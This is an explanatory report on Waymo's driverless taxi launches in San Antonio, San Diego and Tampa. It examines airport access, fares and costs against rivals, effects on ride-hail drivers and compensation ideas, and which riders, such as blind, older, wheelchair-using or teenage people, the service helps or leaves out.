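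If Waymo gets in, its fees will depend on how the airport classifies it. San Diego International Airport's *Ground Transportation Commercial Vehicle Schedule of Fees* (2025) set rates through June 2026. One category of vehicle paid $4.50 for each pickup and each drop-off. Others paid a base rate of $4.75 a trip, or $3.56 if they qualified for an alternative-fuel discount and $9.50 if they did not run on alternative fuel. Waymo's electric cars could qualify for a similar discount.

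Waymo says it plans to serve Tampa International but has not given a date. Florida law gives the airport less bargaining power than San Diego's has. The airport can set a reasonable fee and choose the pickup point, but the state's ban on other local requirements might make it hard to keep Waymo out. It can still affect when service starts, because Waymo needs a workable place to stop.

### Do airport trips depend on freeways?

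Many airport trips need a freeway in practice, even when a car can reach the terminal on ordinary streets. San Francisco International is about 13 miles south of downtown, beside US 101. Driving that distance takes 13 minutes at 60 miles an hour but 39 minutes at 20, a plausible average on streets with traffic lights. Since California's November order barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, riders going from downtown to the airport have had to allow for the slower trip.

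The order is more disruptive for longer trips from San José. Waymo began serving that airport on the same day it introduced public freeway rides in the Bay Area, and KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that passengers could travel as far as San Francisco. That trip is more than 40 miles and would take over two hours at 20 miles an hour. The airport service remains useful for trips within San José, but few people would choose a Waymo to San Francisco without the freeway.

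Dallas Love Field is only a few miles from downtown, but Waymo still wrote in August that it needed freeways to get there "efficiently".

Waymo's service to San Antonio's airport does not depend on freeways and has used ordinary streets from the start. The airport is about eight miles north of downtown, and human drivers usually take US 281, a freeway that runs almost directly there. In light traffic, eight miles takes about nine minutes on the freeway at 55 miles an hour and 19 minutes on streets at 25. The difference shrinks when the freeway is congested.

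San Diego's airport is even closer to downtown, and cars can reach it on Harbor Drive, a surface street. Tampa's airport borders Westshore, which is already in Waymo's service area. Waymo could therefore offer short trips to either airport before it returns to freeways, though trips from La Jolla would have to avoid Interstate 5.

The service area's limits are a bigger obstacle for San Antonio's residents than the lack of freeway service. About 203,000 people live inside the area, in and around a city of roughly 1.5 million. Most of the others would have to travel to the service area first, and for many of them going straight to the airport might be just as easy.

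## What does the service mean for fares, rivals and people who drive for a living?

In the San Francisco Bay Area, which has the best price data, a Waymo ride in late 2025 cost about 13% more than an Uber and 27% more than a Lyft, before tips. Nobody seems to have published comparable fares for San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa. In cities that Waymo entered earlier, ride-hail drivers complete fewer trips an hour than they used to. Their earnings have risen in some places and fallen in others, and no study has isolated the effect of robotaxis.

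### How do Waymo's fares and waits compare?

Waymo quotes a price in the app before the rider confirms the trip. The price depends mainly on distance and expected travel time, and it rises when many people want cars at once. Uber and Lyft price trips in much the same way. Local regulators usually cap taxi rates, so metered fares don't jump when demand does.

The most detailed comparison comes from Obi (2026), a company that tracks prices across ride apps. Obi simulated 94,348 ride requests in the Bay Area between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Particle News. The wait times in the table also come from Particle News, the average fares from This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026), and the medians from TaxiPoint.

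| Service | Average fare | Median fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | $7.39 | 15.3 minutes |

A $2.22 tip makes the average Uber ride cost as much as the average Waymo ride, so someone who tips Uber drivers 15% would pay slightly less in a Waymo. A Lyft rider would have to tip $4.22 to reach the same price.

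Waymo used to charge 30% to 40% more than its human-driven rivals. Sherwood News reported that the gap narrowed because Waymo cut its prices while Uber and Lyft raised theirs. It also reported that the gap had nearly disappeared on longer trips, so the remaining premium must fall mostly on short ones. The service areas in San Antonio and Tampa are small, which keeps trips short, so riders there could easily face a premium above the 13% in the Bay Area.

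The Bay Area prices are also an imperfect guide to fares in the new cities for other reasons. Obi collected them between Thanksgiving and New Year's Day, when demand is unusual. Uber and Lyft rides also tend to cost less in Texas and Florida than in California, which guarantees drivers minimum pay, so Waymo would have to charge less in San Antonio than in San Francisco to keep its promise of "comparable" fares.

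No 2026 study seems to have compared Waymo with taxis. The minimum taxi fare at San Antonio's airport is $20, about the price of an average Waymo ride in the Bay Area, so Waymo may well be cheaper for a short trip from the terminal.

Waits are likely to be longer in San Antonio than in the Bay Area. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) put Waymo's Bay Area fleet at roughly 1,000 cars during the study and Tesla's at about 156. Tesla spread its cars over 400 square miles, or about 0.4 cars per square mile. If San Antonio has 40 Waymos, it has about 0.7 per square mile, much closer to Tesla's density than to Waymo's in the Bay Area. Waits also depend on demand, but a fleet that thin can't have a car near everyone. In Obi's survey of 2,002 people in states with driverless rides, waiting time was the second biggest concern, after price.

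Waymo also sells a $30 monthly membership. In *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, Miller (2026) thought it offered little for the money. For someone who rides four times a month, the membership would have to be worth $7.50 per ride to break even.

### What does a driverless trip cost to provide?

Waymo doesn't have to pay a driver. Gridwise, which tracks ride-hail drivers' earnings, put their average gross pay at $15.78 per trip nationwide in the second quarter of 2026. But drivers pay for their own cars, fuel and repairs out of that. Waymo has to cover those costs itself, along with remote staff and depots for charging and cleaning its cars.

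Waymo doesn't publish its cost per trip, so the table is a rough estimate. It uses Waymo's national averages for March, which were 24 paid trips a day per car and eight miles of driving per trip, including empty driving. The hours of remote staff time come from the February figures Waymo gave Senator Markey. The prices and wages are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $80,000, lasting four years | $2.28 |
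| Electricity | 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, at 25 cents each | $0.80 |
| Cleaning and depots | $60 per car per day | $2.50 |
| Repairs and insurance | 25 cents a mile | $2.00 |
| Remote staff | 11,760 hours a week at $30 an hour, for 400,000 rides | $0.88 |
| Total | | $8.46 |

On these assumptions, a driverless trip costs about $7.30 less than a human driver's pay. The estimate leaves out engineering, computing, mapping, customer service and the months of test driving before service opens in a city.

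The saving depends heavily on how many trips each car makes. Uber pays a driver little or nothing when nobody wants a ride, but a Waymo costs about $115 a day in depreciation and depot costs even if it never moves. At 12 trips a day, the cost per trip rises to about $13.25. Below nine or ten trips a day, the robotaxi costs more than the driver.

A small fleet raises the cost of each trip. In San Antonio, Waymo has to spread the cost of a depot, a local manager and arrangements with first responders over a few dozen cars, and those costs could be much the same for several hundred. Waymo may therefore lose money on every trip there while making money on trips in San Francisco.

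### Can Waymo afford its losses?

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that also sells internet service. Hong reported that the division's revenue rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while its operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion. Waymo's revenue may have grown faster than the division's if other businesses in it shrank.

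Asplund, in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, estimated Waymo's annualized revenue at $355 million in February 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride, close to the median fare Obi found.

If Waymo accounted for the whole $2.05 billion loss and gave 500,000 rides a week, it lost about $315 per ride. It may have been giving many more rides by then. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) discusses a much higher total, and at four million trips a month the loss would be about $170 per ride. Both figures are far more than running a car for one trip could plausibly cost, so most of the loss must come from developing the technology and preparing new cities, which Waymo would have to pay for even if it gave no rides.

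Waymo can cover losses like these for some time. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) listed Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital as the lead investors in its $16 billion funding round in February, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cited earlier reports that Alphabet would put in $13 billion. If so, outside investors supplied only about $3 billion, and Waymo still depends mostly on Alphabet, its parent, for funding.

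In October, Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Lenders charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026). That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, more than half of what Waymo would collect in a year from 500,000 rides a week at $17 each. When Waymo was still seeking $2 billion to $3 billion, an unnamed source told Octus that the deal would be among the largest ever for a company losing money on its operations.

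Waymo plans to use some of the loan to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At $80,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost about $1.3 billion, so paying for them is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding enough riders to keep them busy could be harder, which gives Waymo a reason to lower fares.

### Which rivals are in the three cities?

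Uber and Lyft are still Waymo's main competition. KQED (2025) reported that more people in San Francisco were ordering Waymos than Lyfts with human drivers, but Waymo had been building its business there for years. In September 2026, Uber announced that it would lay off 3,300 people, nearly 10% of its workforce, as competition from robotaxis grew (Gunn, 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*). That figure doesn't count drivers who lost work, because Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors rather than employees.

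Tesla is Waymo's first robotaxi rival in San Antonio. It began carrying passengers there on November 9, which was 26 days after Waymo opened to everyone, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). Tesla also operates in Tampa, and it doesn't seem to have published a fleet size for either city.

In the Bay Area, Tesla's cars still had a human safety driver during Obi's study, while Waymo's had nobody at the wheel. A Barclays analyst cited by Axios thought Tesla might not get California permits for fully driverless service until 2027. Texas and Florida don't require a person in the car, so Tesla could run without one in San Antonio and Tampa. A safe ride with an employee supervising is much weaker evidence that the car can drive itself, so it's useful for riders comparing the two companies to check whether one is on board.

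Tesla's low Bay Area fares probably didn't cover its costs. If a safety driver earns $25 an hour and the car completes two trips an hour, the wages alone come to $12.50 a trip, more than the average fare of $8.17. Obi compared this pricing to how Uber and Lyft undercut existing services when they started. Similar prices in San Antonio would put pressure on Waymo and human drivers, though a 15-minute wait would limit how many customers Tesla could take.

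Amazon's Zoox does not seem to have announced a start date in any of the three cities, but it already faces opposition in San Diego. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that council members and labor leaders planned to address the expansion of Zoox, Waymo and Tesla. The federal limit on vehicles without a steering wheel could also slow Zoox's growth.

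### What has happened to drivers in other cities?

Most of the available measurements come from Gridwise, which has compared cities with robotaxis to the rest of the country several times.

| Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay over a year, in an earlier study | Down 3.8% to 6.9% in four cities | Up 1.0% in cities without robotaxis |
| Trips per hour, late 2024 to late 2025 | Down 5.3% | Down 2.6% nationwide |
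| Hourly pay, in the January 2026 report | Los Angeles down 3.7%, San Francisco down 1.7%, Phoenix down 0.4% | Up 1.8% nationwide |
| Platform's fee per trip, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Down 13.8% | Up 19.2% nationwide |

The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers, reported on the earlier study. Quartz reported the trips per hour, and The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips* reported the pay changes in individual cities.

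Trips per hour fell about 2.7 percentage points more in robotaxi cities than nationwide. For a driver who used to complete 80 trips a week, the difference is about two trips, or $34 at the national average. That loss matters to someone on a low income, but it leaves most of the driver's work in place.

Some drivers describe much larger losses. Experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had dropped 30% to 40% in a year, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). But Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that hourly pay fell in only three of the five robotaxi cities it studied, and neither Austin nor Atlanta was among them.

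Both accounts could be true. A citywide average includes drivers who work in suburbs that Waymo doesn't serve, while drivers who depend on downtown trips compete with Waymo all day. Drivers who have lost a lot of money are also more likely to talk to a reporter or join a union campaign. San Antonio's service area covers only a small part of the city, so a modest citywide change could hide a large loss for drivers around the River Walk.

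### Why did pay rise in San Francisco?

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, although Waymo had taken a large share of the market. The data run through the second quarter of 2026.

Uber and Lyft had started keeping less of each fare. The median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 while the median price for riders stayed at $16.95, which left drivers roughly $1.46 more per trip. Across the five robotaxi cities, drivers' bonuses also rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, though other incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

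One explanation is that Uber and Lyft cut their fees to stop drivers from leaving. With too few drivers, riders would wait longer and more of them would switch to Waymo. If that is right, competition from robotaxis has cost the platforms money and protected some drivers.

But average pay among people who still drive leaves out those who quit. Suppose ten drivers each earn $1,000 a week, then four quit and the other six earn $1,160 each. Average pay rises 16%, but total weekly pay falls from $10,000 to $6,960. Gridwise's summary doesn't say how many drivers left San Francisco, so it's unclear whether drivers as a group are better off.

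Los Angeles drivers did worse, working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. Uber and Lyft reduced their fee rate by only 3.3% there, compared with 46% in San Francisco. Drivers in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio therefore can't count on the two companies to make up for lost trips by cutting fees.

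Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in a market. A proper test would compare drivers who work mostly inside a new service area with similar drivers just outside it, before and after Waymo starts. The October openings make such a study possible, but nobody seems to have published one.

### How much work could local drivers lose?

Nobody seems to have published a count of people who drive for hire inside the three service areas. Taxi permits are easy to count, but Uber and Lyft drivers often work part time, use both apps and cross city boundaries, so even a citywide count would not show how many people rely on the income.

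If a full-time ride-hail driver completes two trips an hour for eight hours, or 16 a day, a Waymo that makes 24 trips a day matches one and a half drivers. Forty Waymos in San Antonio would then make roughly as many trips as 60 full-time drivers, a small number for a city of 1.5 million people. At the same rate, 20,000 Waymos nationwide would match about 30,000 drivers.

That last figure is a forecast based on a company's plans, and it assumes, probably wrongly, that every Waymo ride replaces one with a human driver. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to compare Uber customers who had started using Waymo with customers in the same cities who had never tried it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by nearly the same percentage in both groups. Those who used Waymo took 11% more rides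 in total, so most of their Waymo rides seem to have been extra.

This is useful evidence, but it covers only 268 people, all unusually heavy Waymo users. People may also try Waymo because they have begun to need more rides, for example after selling a car, so their Uber trips might have gone up without Waymo.

If the losses grow, drivers' pay could fall sharply, as it did for some taxi drivers after Uber and Lyft arrived. In Los Angeles, taxi trips fell by nearly 30% in the three years after the two services started there, Fortune (2016) reported. At one cab company, drivers' take-home pay dropped from $800 a week to between $400 and $500. Pay fell faster than trips because drivers still owed the same rent for their taxis. An Uber driver with a car loan also has fixed payments, so a small drop in trips can take a large part of what is left after expenses.

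A study led by George Washington University researchers found that robotaxis may not replace all drivers in the near future, partly because drivers do more than steer, according to GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). For example, drivers lift suitcases and help people to the door. They also serve neighborhoods outside Waymo's area and can use freeways.

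### Do lower fares and new jobs make up for the losses?

Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, told Times of San Diego before the launch that many professional drivers would lose their main source of income. He also argued that no machine could replace the human connection between a driver and a customer. Councilman Sean Elo-Rivera objected to companies replacing workers to raise profits without giving the community a say.

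Alan Gin, an economist at the University of San Diego, said that drivers usually live locally while Waymo belongs to Alphabet, so more of the fare would leave the area. He was the only one of the 13 economists and executives in Molnar's 2025 newspaper column, *Some San Diego lawmakers want to ban self-driving taxis*, to support a ban, and none of the 13 drove for a living.

Gin's point about local money looks right. A human driver receives about $15.78 a trip and probably spends much of it nearby. In the cost estimate above, cleaning, depots and electricity come to $3.30, or $5.30 with all repairs and insurance included.

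Caroline Freund of UC San Diego replied in the same column that people raised similar fears about Uber and Lyft, but new jobs appeared as old ones disappeared. There is some evidence of that with Waymo. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) argues more broadly that robotaxis move work into other roles.

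The new roles probably provide far fewer hours of work than driving does. If two thirds of the $60 daily depot cost goes to wages at $25 an hour, each car supports 1.6 hours of depot work a day, while human drivers would need 12 hours to make the same 24 trips. Remote assistance adds about 40 minutes per car a day, but none of that work is in the three cities. A depot job may offer steadier pay than driving, but it won't suit everyone who chose driving for the flexible hours.

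Lower fares haven't yet offset the loss either, since Waymo still costs more than Uber and Lyft before tips. Riders gain a safer trip on ordinary streets and another choice of service. Those benefits are large, and riders far outnumber drivers. The case for compensation is that a driver who loses a third of their income gets very little of those benefits.

### Should drivers get compensation?

James Hamilton, an economist at UC San Diego, suggested in Molnar's column that Waymo pay $5,000 to everyone who holds a taxi permit in San Diego, plus an annual fee of at least twice what the city collects from taxi permits. The $5,000 payment would be simple to administer because the city already knows who holds a permit. But it would exclude Uber and Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo most directly, and people who rent a taxi from a permit holder. The amount is also modest, equal to about 317 average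 ride-hail trips, or four weeks of full-time driving.

Atlanta's drivers want a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for a "driver transition fund" that would provide training and grants. Usefully, the fee would raise more as rides increase. San Antonio's 40 cars would make about 350,000 trips a year, so the same fee there would raise $175,000 to $350,000. At $5,000 per driver, that would help 35 to 70 drivers a year, which is reasonable given that those cars could replace 60 full-time jobs' worth of trips.

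A $1 fee would add about 5% to a $20 fare, and riders would probably pay part of it. Some might go back to human-driven cars, which crash more often on ordinary streets. A small fee is unlikely to make many riders switch, but a very high one would reduce the safety benefit.

Portland, Oregon, where Waymo has not yet launched, considered charging robotaxis by the mile. Pickar (2026), in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, reported that council members also discussed retraining fees and limits on fleet size. Unlike a fee per ride, a mileage fee would discourage driving without passengers. At 10 cents a mile, the fee for an eight-mile trip would be 80 cents. A fleet limit protects drivers more directly, but it means longer waits and higher fares for riders and provides no money to drivers who have already lost work.

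Retraining only helps if it leads to a better job. Austin Neudecker, an executive who opposed a ban in San Diego, proposed taxing robotaxi companies to pay for job placement as well as training. Cash would be more useful to an older driver who doesn't plan to start a new career, and it would let drivers choose whether to pay for a course or clear a car loan.

A per-ride fee that funds cash grants is therefore the most promising of these ideas, though deciding who qualifies would be the hard part. The fund would need to include ride-hail drivers, give priority to those who earned most of their income inside the service area, and check their claims against app records. Otherwise, thousands of people who drove a few evenings a year could use up the money.

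None of the three cities can adopt such a fee on its own, because their states control driverless taxi regulation. State lawmakers could create one, and doing so would be easier now, while the fleets are small and a $1 fee has little effect on Waymo's plans.

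## Which riders does the service help, and whom does it leave out?

The service is most useful to blind people and older adults who no longer drive, as long as they have a smartphone, can walk to the car and are traveling within the service area. Waymo has no driverless car for people who must ride in their wheelchairs, and in late October it listed no accessible vans for San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa. Since December 2, teenagers in San Antonio have been able to ride without an adult. But about six in seven San Antonians live outside the service area.

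### What do blind and older riders gain?

Federal law requires drivers to accept service dogs, but a driver who sees a dog at the curb can still cancel and leave. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that its drivers routinely refused people with service dogs. Uber disputed this. In Waymo's September launch post, Julia Cardenas, who heads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, said she never knows whether a driver will turn her dog away.

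A Waymo has no driver who could refuse a rider with a service animal. Riders don't have to tell the company about the animal or show paperwork, and they can take extra time to settle it in the car. This is the most convincing part of Waymo's case, because the benefit comes directly from having no driver.

The other main benefit is not having to ask for a lift. In Waymo's October announcement, Scott Young, board chair of Tampa's Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, said that many of the group's clients lost their sight later in life and now rely on family and friends. "With Waymo, they get their independence back," he said. Laura Streed of AARP Florida, which represents older people, was more measured, calling the service "another great option" for those who no longer want to drive.

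Paul Downey of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation wrote in Times of San Diego in December 2025 that nearly 22% of older people in San Diego County live alone. He argued that losing the ability to drive often leads to isolation, and that driverless cars are dependable because they "don't cancel". But San Antonio went five months without service, which is a good reason to doubt that the cars are dependable. Downey also described a widow who sees specialists across the county, but Waymo's service area covers only about 2% of the county's land.

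Waymo's announcement also said the service was helping older San Diegans do more, and quoted the foundation's founder, Bob Kelly, in support. Kelly called transportation "the lifeline of independence for older adults" and said the technology was about inclusion. Downey had quoted him saying almost the same thing eight months before Waymo admitted its first public riders in the city, so his words are better read as a hope than as a report of how older riders have used the service. Waymo does not seem to have published how many older or blind people use the service.

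### Which of these groups have ties to Waymo?

Waymo takes part in the San Diego foundation's No Senior Alone campaign, according to Downey. The National Federation of the Blind's *2026 National Convention Sponsors* lists Waymo as a top-tier sponsor. The American Council of the Blind, a separate organization, thanked Waymo for sponsoring its own convention.

Huneycutt noted that the San Diego foundation and the federation's San Diego chapter wrote to California regulators in May to support Waymo's expansion. Waymo (2026) counted 111 organizations behind an earlier round of letters, including the San Diego Center for the Blind and the Braille Institute of San Diego. The company gives some nonprofits sponsorship money and free or cheaper rides, but it did not say which of the 111 had received either.

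No similar tie is apparent for AARP Florida or Tampa's Lighthouse. Young had also tried the service and told FOX 13 News that his ride was "absolutely awesome".

These ties are a reason to look for evidence beyond the endorsements, but they don't mean the endorsements are insincere. Uber and Lyft also sponsored the federation's convention, at a lower level, and drivers were refusing riders with guide dogs long before Waymo reached San Diego.

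### How does a blind rider find the car?

A sighted rider can look for the right car and walk over to it, but a blind rider may have to listen for it on a noisy street, and an electric car makes little sound when it stops.

Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing that includes its safety plan for California passengers, describes several features that help:

- The app gives walking directions, with vibrations and a compass that points toward the car.
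- Once the car has stopped at the pickup point, the rider can make it honk or play a chime.
- Support staff can look through the car's cameras, guide the rider by phone and delay the car's departure.
- During the trip, the car can announce what it is doing, such as why it is yielding.

Waymo tests its app with the screen readers built into iPhones and Android phones. San Diego's Ojais have braille markings, a low step, a flat floor and a handle for riders who need support, according to Quartz (2026). Riders who are unsteady on their feet may find San Antonio's Jaguars harder to get into.

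The walk to the car is still a problem. Riders can choose a setting that minimizes walking and makes the car much less likely to stop across the street, though the trip may take longer. Waymo warns that even with this setting, some people will have to walk for a few minutes. A blind person who travels alone every day may find that easy, but an 85-year-old with a bad hip may not be able to do it.

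The end of the trip can be harder, because the car stops at the curb and the rider still has to find the entrance. A helpful taxi driver might walk a passenger to the clinic door, carry a bag or notice that the address is wrong. Waymo's support staff can describe what the cameras show, but they can't give physical help. People who need that kind of help are better off with a human driver, if they can find one who will provide it.

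### Can wheelchair users ride?

People who can move from a wheelchair into a car seat may be able to use a Waymo if the chair folds. Since there is no driver to help, they have to put the chair in the trunk themselves or bring someone who can.

Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a disability rights advocate who uses a power wheelchair, told News From The States that these chairs don't fold and won't fit in the trunk. Their users need a vehicle with a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. Streetsblog (2026) reported that no car on the market is both wheelchair accessible and suitable for Waymo's system. Electric cars are harder to make accessible because the battery is usually under the floor, where it gets in the way of a ramp.

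Waymo directs riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle to vans with human drivers. The table shows the arrangements listed on Waymo's help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* about a week after the October opening.

| City | How to get an accessible van | Driverless? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | Request one in the Waymo app | No |
| Phoenix | Call Waymo's support staff, who order it | No |
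| Las Vegas | Call one of three local cab companies | No |
| San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa | No instructions | No driverless option |

Waymo may have arranged for vans in the three new cities without updating the page, but riders can't easily use a van they can't find out about. In its January safety plan, the company said it was working to offer vans in more of its service areas.

The company doesn't publish waiting times for the vans in any city. Brickl told Streetsblog that contracted rides can cost more and take longer to arrive than ordinary ones. The usual alternative is a transit agency's paratransit service, which passengers normally have to book at least a day ahead.

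Las Vegas is a useful comparison because Nevada requires driverless car companies to provide accessible vehicles on request. In August, Brickl petitioned the state to halt Waymo's rollout there until the company complied. Waymo had no contract for accessible rides in Nevada when Streetsblog reported on the petition in September, but by late October it was giving riders the numbers of the three cab companies. The law and the petition may both have contributed to this change. Calling a cab company is still much less convenient than booking a ride in the app.

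Disabled people in other cities are also split over the service. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* found that blind residents of Washington were excited about driverless cars, while wheelchair users were troubled by a bill that would not require accessible ones. Driverless cars give blind people a ride that no driver can refuse. Power wheelchair users gain nothing from inaccessible cars and could lose out if those cars take business from the taxi companies that run accessible vans.

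### What did San Diego's Accessibility Advisory Board ask for?

On March 11, 2026, nearly six months before Waymo's first public rides in the city, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board wrote to the mayor, the city council and the transit system. It wanted the city to set conditions before the launch:

- At least 10% of the fleet should be wheelchair accessible and available around the clock, with waits equal to those for other vehicles.
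- Waymo should have a hotline and a formal complaints procedure for disabled and older riders.
- The city should receive yearly reports on complaints, audit the service regularly and have a way to enforce the rules.

The board was also much less optimistic than the seniors' foundation about older riders. It warned that those who struggle with smartphones could be stranded, with nobody there to help when something goes wrong. Both could be right, since older people vary widely in how easily they use apps.

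Equal waits would be harder to achieve than the 10% share. With one van for every nine cars, the nearest van would typically be about three times as far away as the nearest car, if both were equally busy. To make waits equal, Waymo would need more vans or have to keep some idle. Staffing would also be expensive, because a van that runs all day, every day needs at least four full-time drivers. A limit on waiting times would probably serve riders better than a quota, because it would let Waymo work out how many vans it needs.

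It is unclear whether the mayor, the council or the transit system replied to the board. The city could not have imposed these conditions anyway, because California doesn't let cities regulate robotaxis. State regulators require a company's safety measures to work for passengers with disabilities, but they set no minimum number of accessible vehicles when they approved Waymo's plan in August.

### Can teenagers ride alone?

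San Antonio teenagers have been able to open their own Waymo accounts since December 2, 2026 (Dutta, 2026). The accounts are for ages 13 to 17, and each must be linked to a parent's or guardian's account. Waymo also offers them in Tampa. When Waymo introduced the accounts in Phoenix in July 2025, the minimum age was 14 (Waymo, 2025).

A teenager can bring up to three guests, who must also be at least 13. Waymo doesn't make clear whether the guests need their own accounts, so parents may want to ask who else will be in the car.

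Parents have limited control over a teenager's rides. They approve the account and get a receipt for each trip, but the teenager has to tap a button to share the car's progress with them. Waymo doesn't mention any way for a parent to limit destinations or hours. If something goes wrong, support staff contact the teenager, may bring a parent into the call and can send another car.

No objections from San Antonio's parents, schools or officials seem to have been reported in the first few days. The most obvious worry is that a car will get stuck. In Atlanta's May flood, an adult passenger gave up on her Waymo and took an Uber. A 13-year-old might find that decision much harder. But the teenager isn't alone with a driver they don't know, and on ordinary streets the car is much less likely to crash than one driven by a human. Allowing the trips seems reasonable in good weather, especially if the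 family agrees that the teenager will always share the trip.

Teenagers in San Diego still need an adult with them to ride. California did not allow unaccompanied minors in driverless cars when Waymo began offering teen accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Begins Offering Teen Accounts, Starting in Metro Phoenix* (2025), and Waymo kept the minimum age at 18 in its January safety plan. Waymo also limits its accessible vans to adults, so a 16-year-old who uses a power wheelchair can't order one even in cities that have them.

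### Which neighborhoods are left out?

| City | Residents in the service area | City population (2020 census) | Ratio | Examples inside | Examples outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 203,000 | 1.43 million | 14% | Downtown, Southtown, Alamo Heights | Stone Oak, the far West Side, the far South Side |
| San Diego | 554,000 | 1.39 million | 40% | Logan Heights, Clairemont, La Jolla | San Ysidro, Otay Mesa, Rancho Bernardo |
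| Tampa | 173,000 | 385,000 | 45% | Hyde Park, Westshore, Ybor City | New Tampa |

The percentages are approximate, partly because San Antonio's service area includes several small cities. The places in the last column are well outside the boundaries that Waymo and local reporters have described.

Waymo serves some poorer neighborhoods as well as rich ones. Its San Diego zone includes Logan Heights, one of the city's poorer areas, and its San Antonio zone includes both wealthy Terrell Hills and part of the East Side. But most of the places left out are far from downtown, and people there who can't drive may have few other ways to get around.

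A rider's destination has to be inside the area too. If every trip ran between the homes of two randomly chosen residents, Waymo could serve about 2% of trips in San Antonio, 16% in San Diego and 20% in Tampa. The real shares are probably higher, since many trips are short and the areas include downtown jobs and entertainment. Even so, the service does little for an older person who needs to reach a doctor or daughter outside the area.

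Waymo's California approval already includes Chula Vista, the large city south of San Diego, so the company could expand there without further state permission once it has enough cars and is satisfied with its tests.

### What if you don't have a smartphone or a credit card?

San Antonio residents can get a ride only through the Waymo app, as the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) explained in March. About a fifth of Americans over 65 don't own a smartphone, and they are among the people most likely to have stopped driving.

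People without a bank account may also have trouble paying, because Waymo doesn't accept the prepaid debit cards that many of them use. About 4% of US households have no bank account, and these households tend to have low incomes. They can still pay cash for a taxi or a bus.

Teenagers also need a smartphone and a Google account. Phones designed for children, such as Gabb's, don't work with the app, so a family that chose one to keep a 13-year-old off social media would have to buy another phone.

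Letting people book by phone would help older riders who have only a basic cell phone or a landline. Waymo's support staff already order vans for wheelchair users in Phoenix, so they could probably do the same with driverless cars. The rider would still need a way to find and unlock the car.
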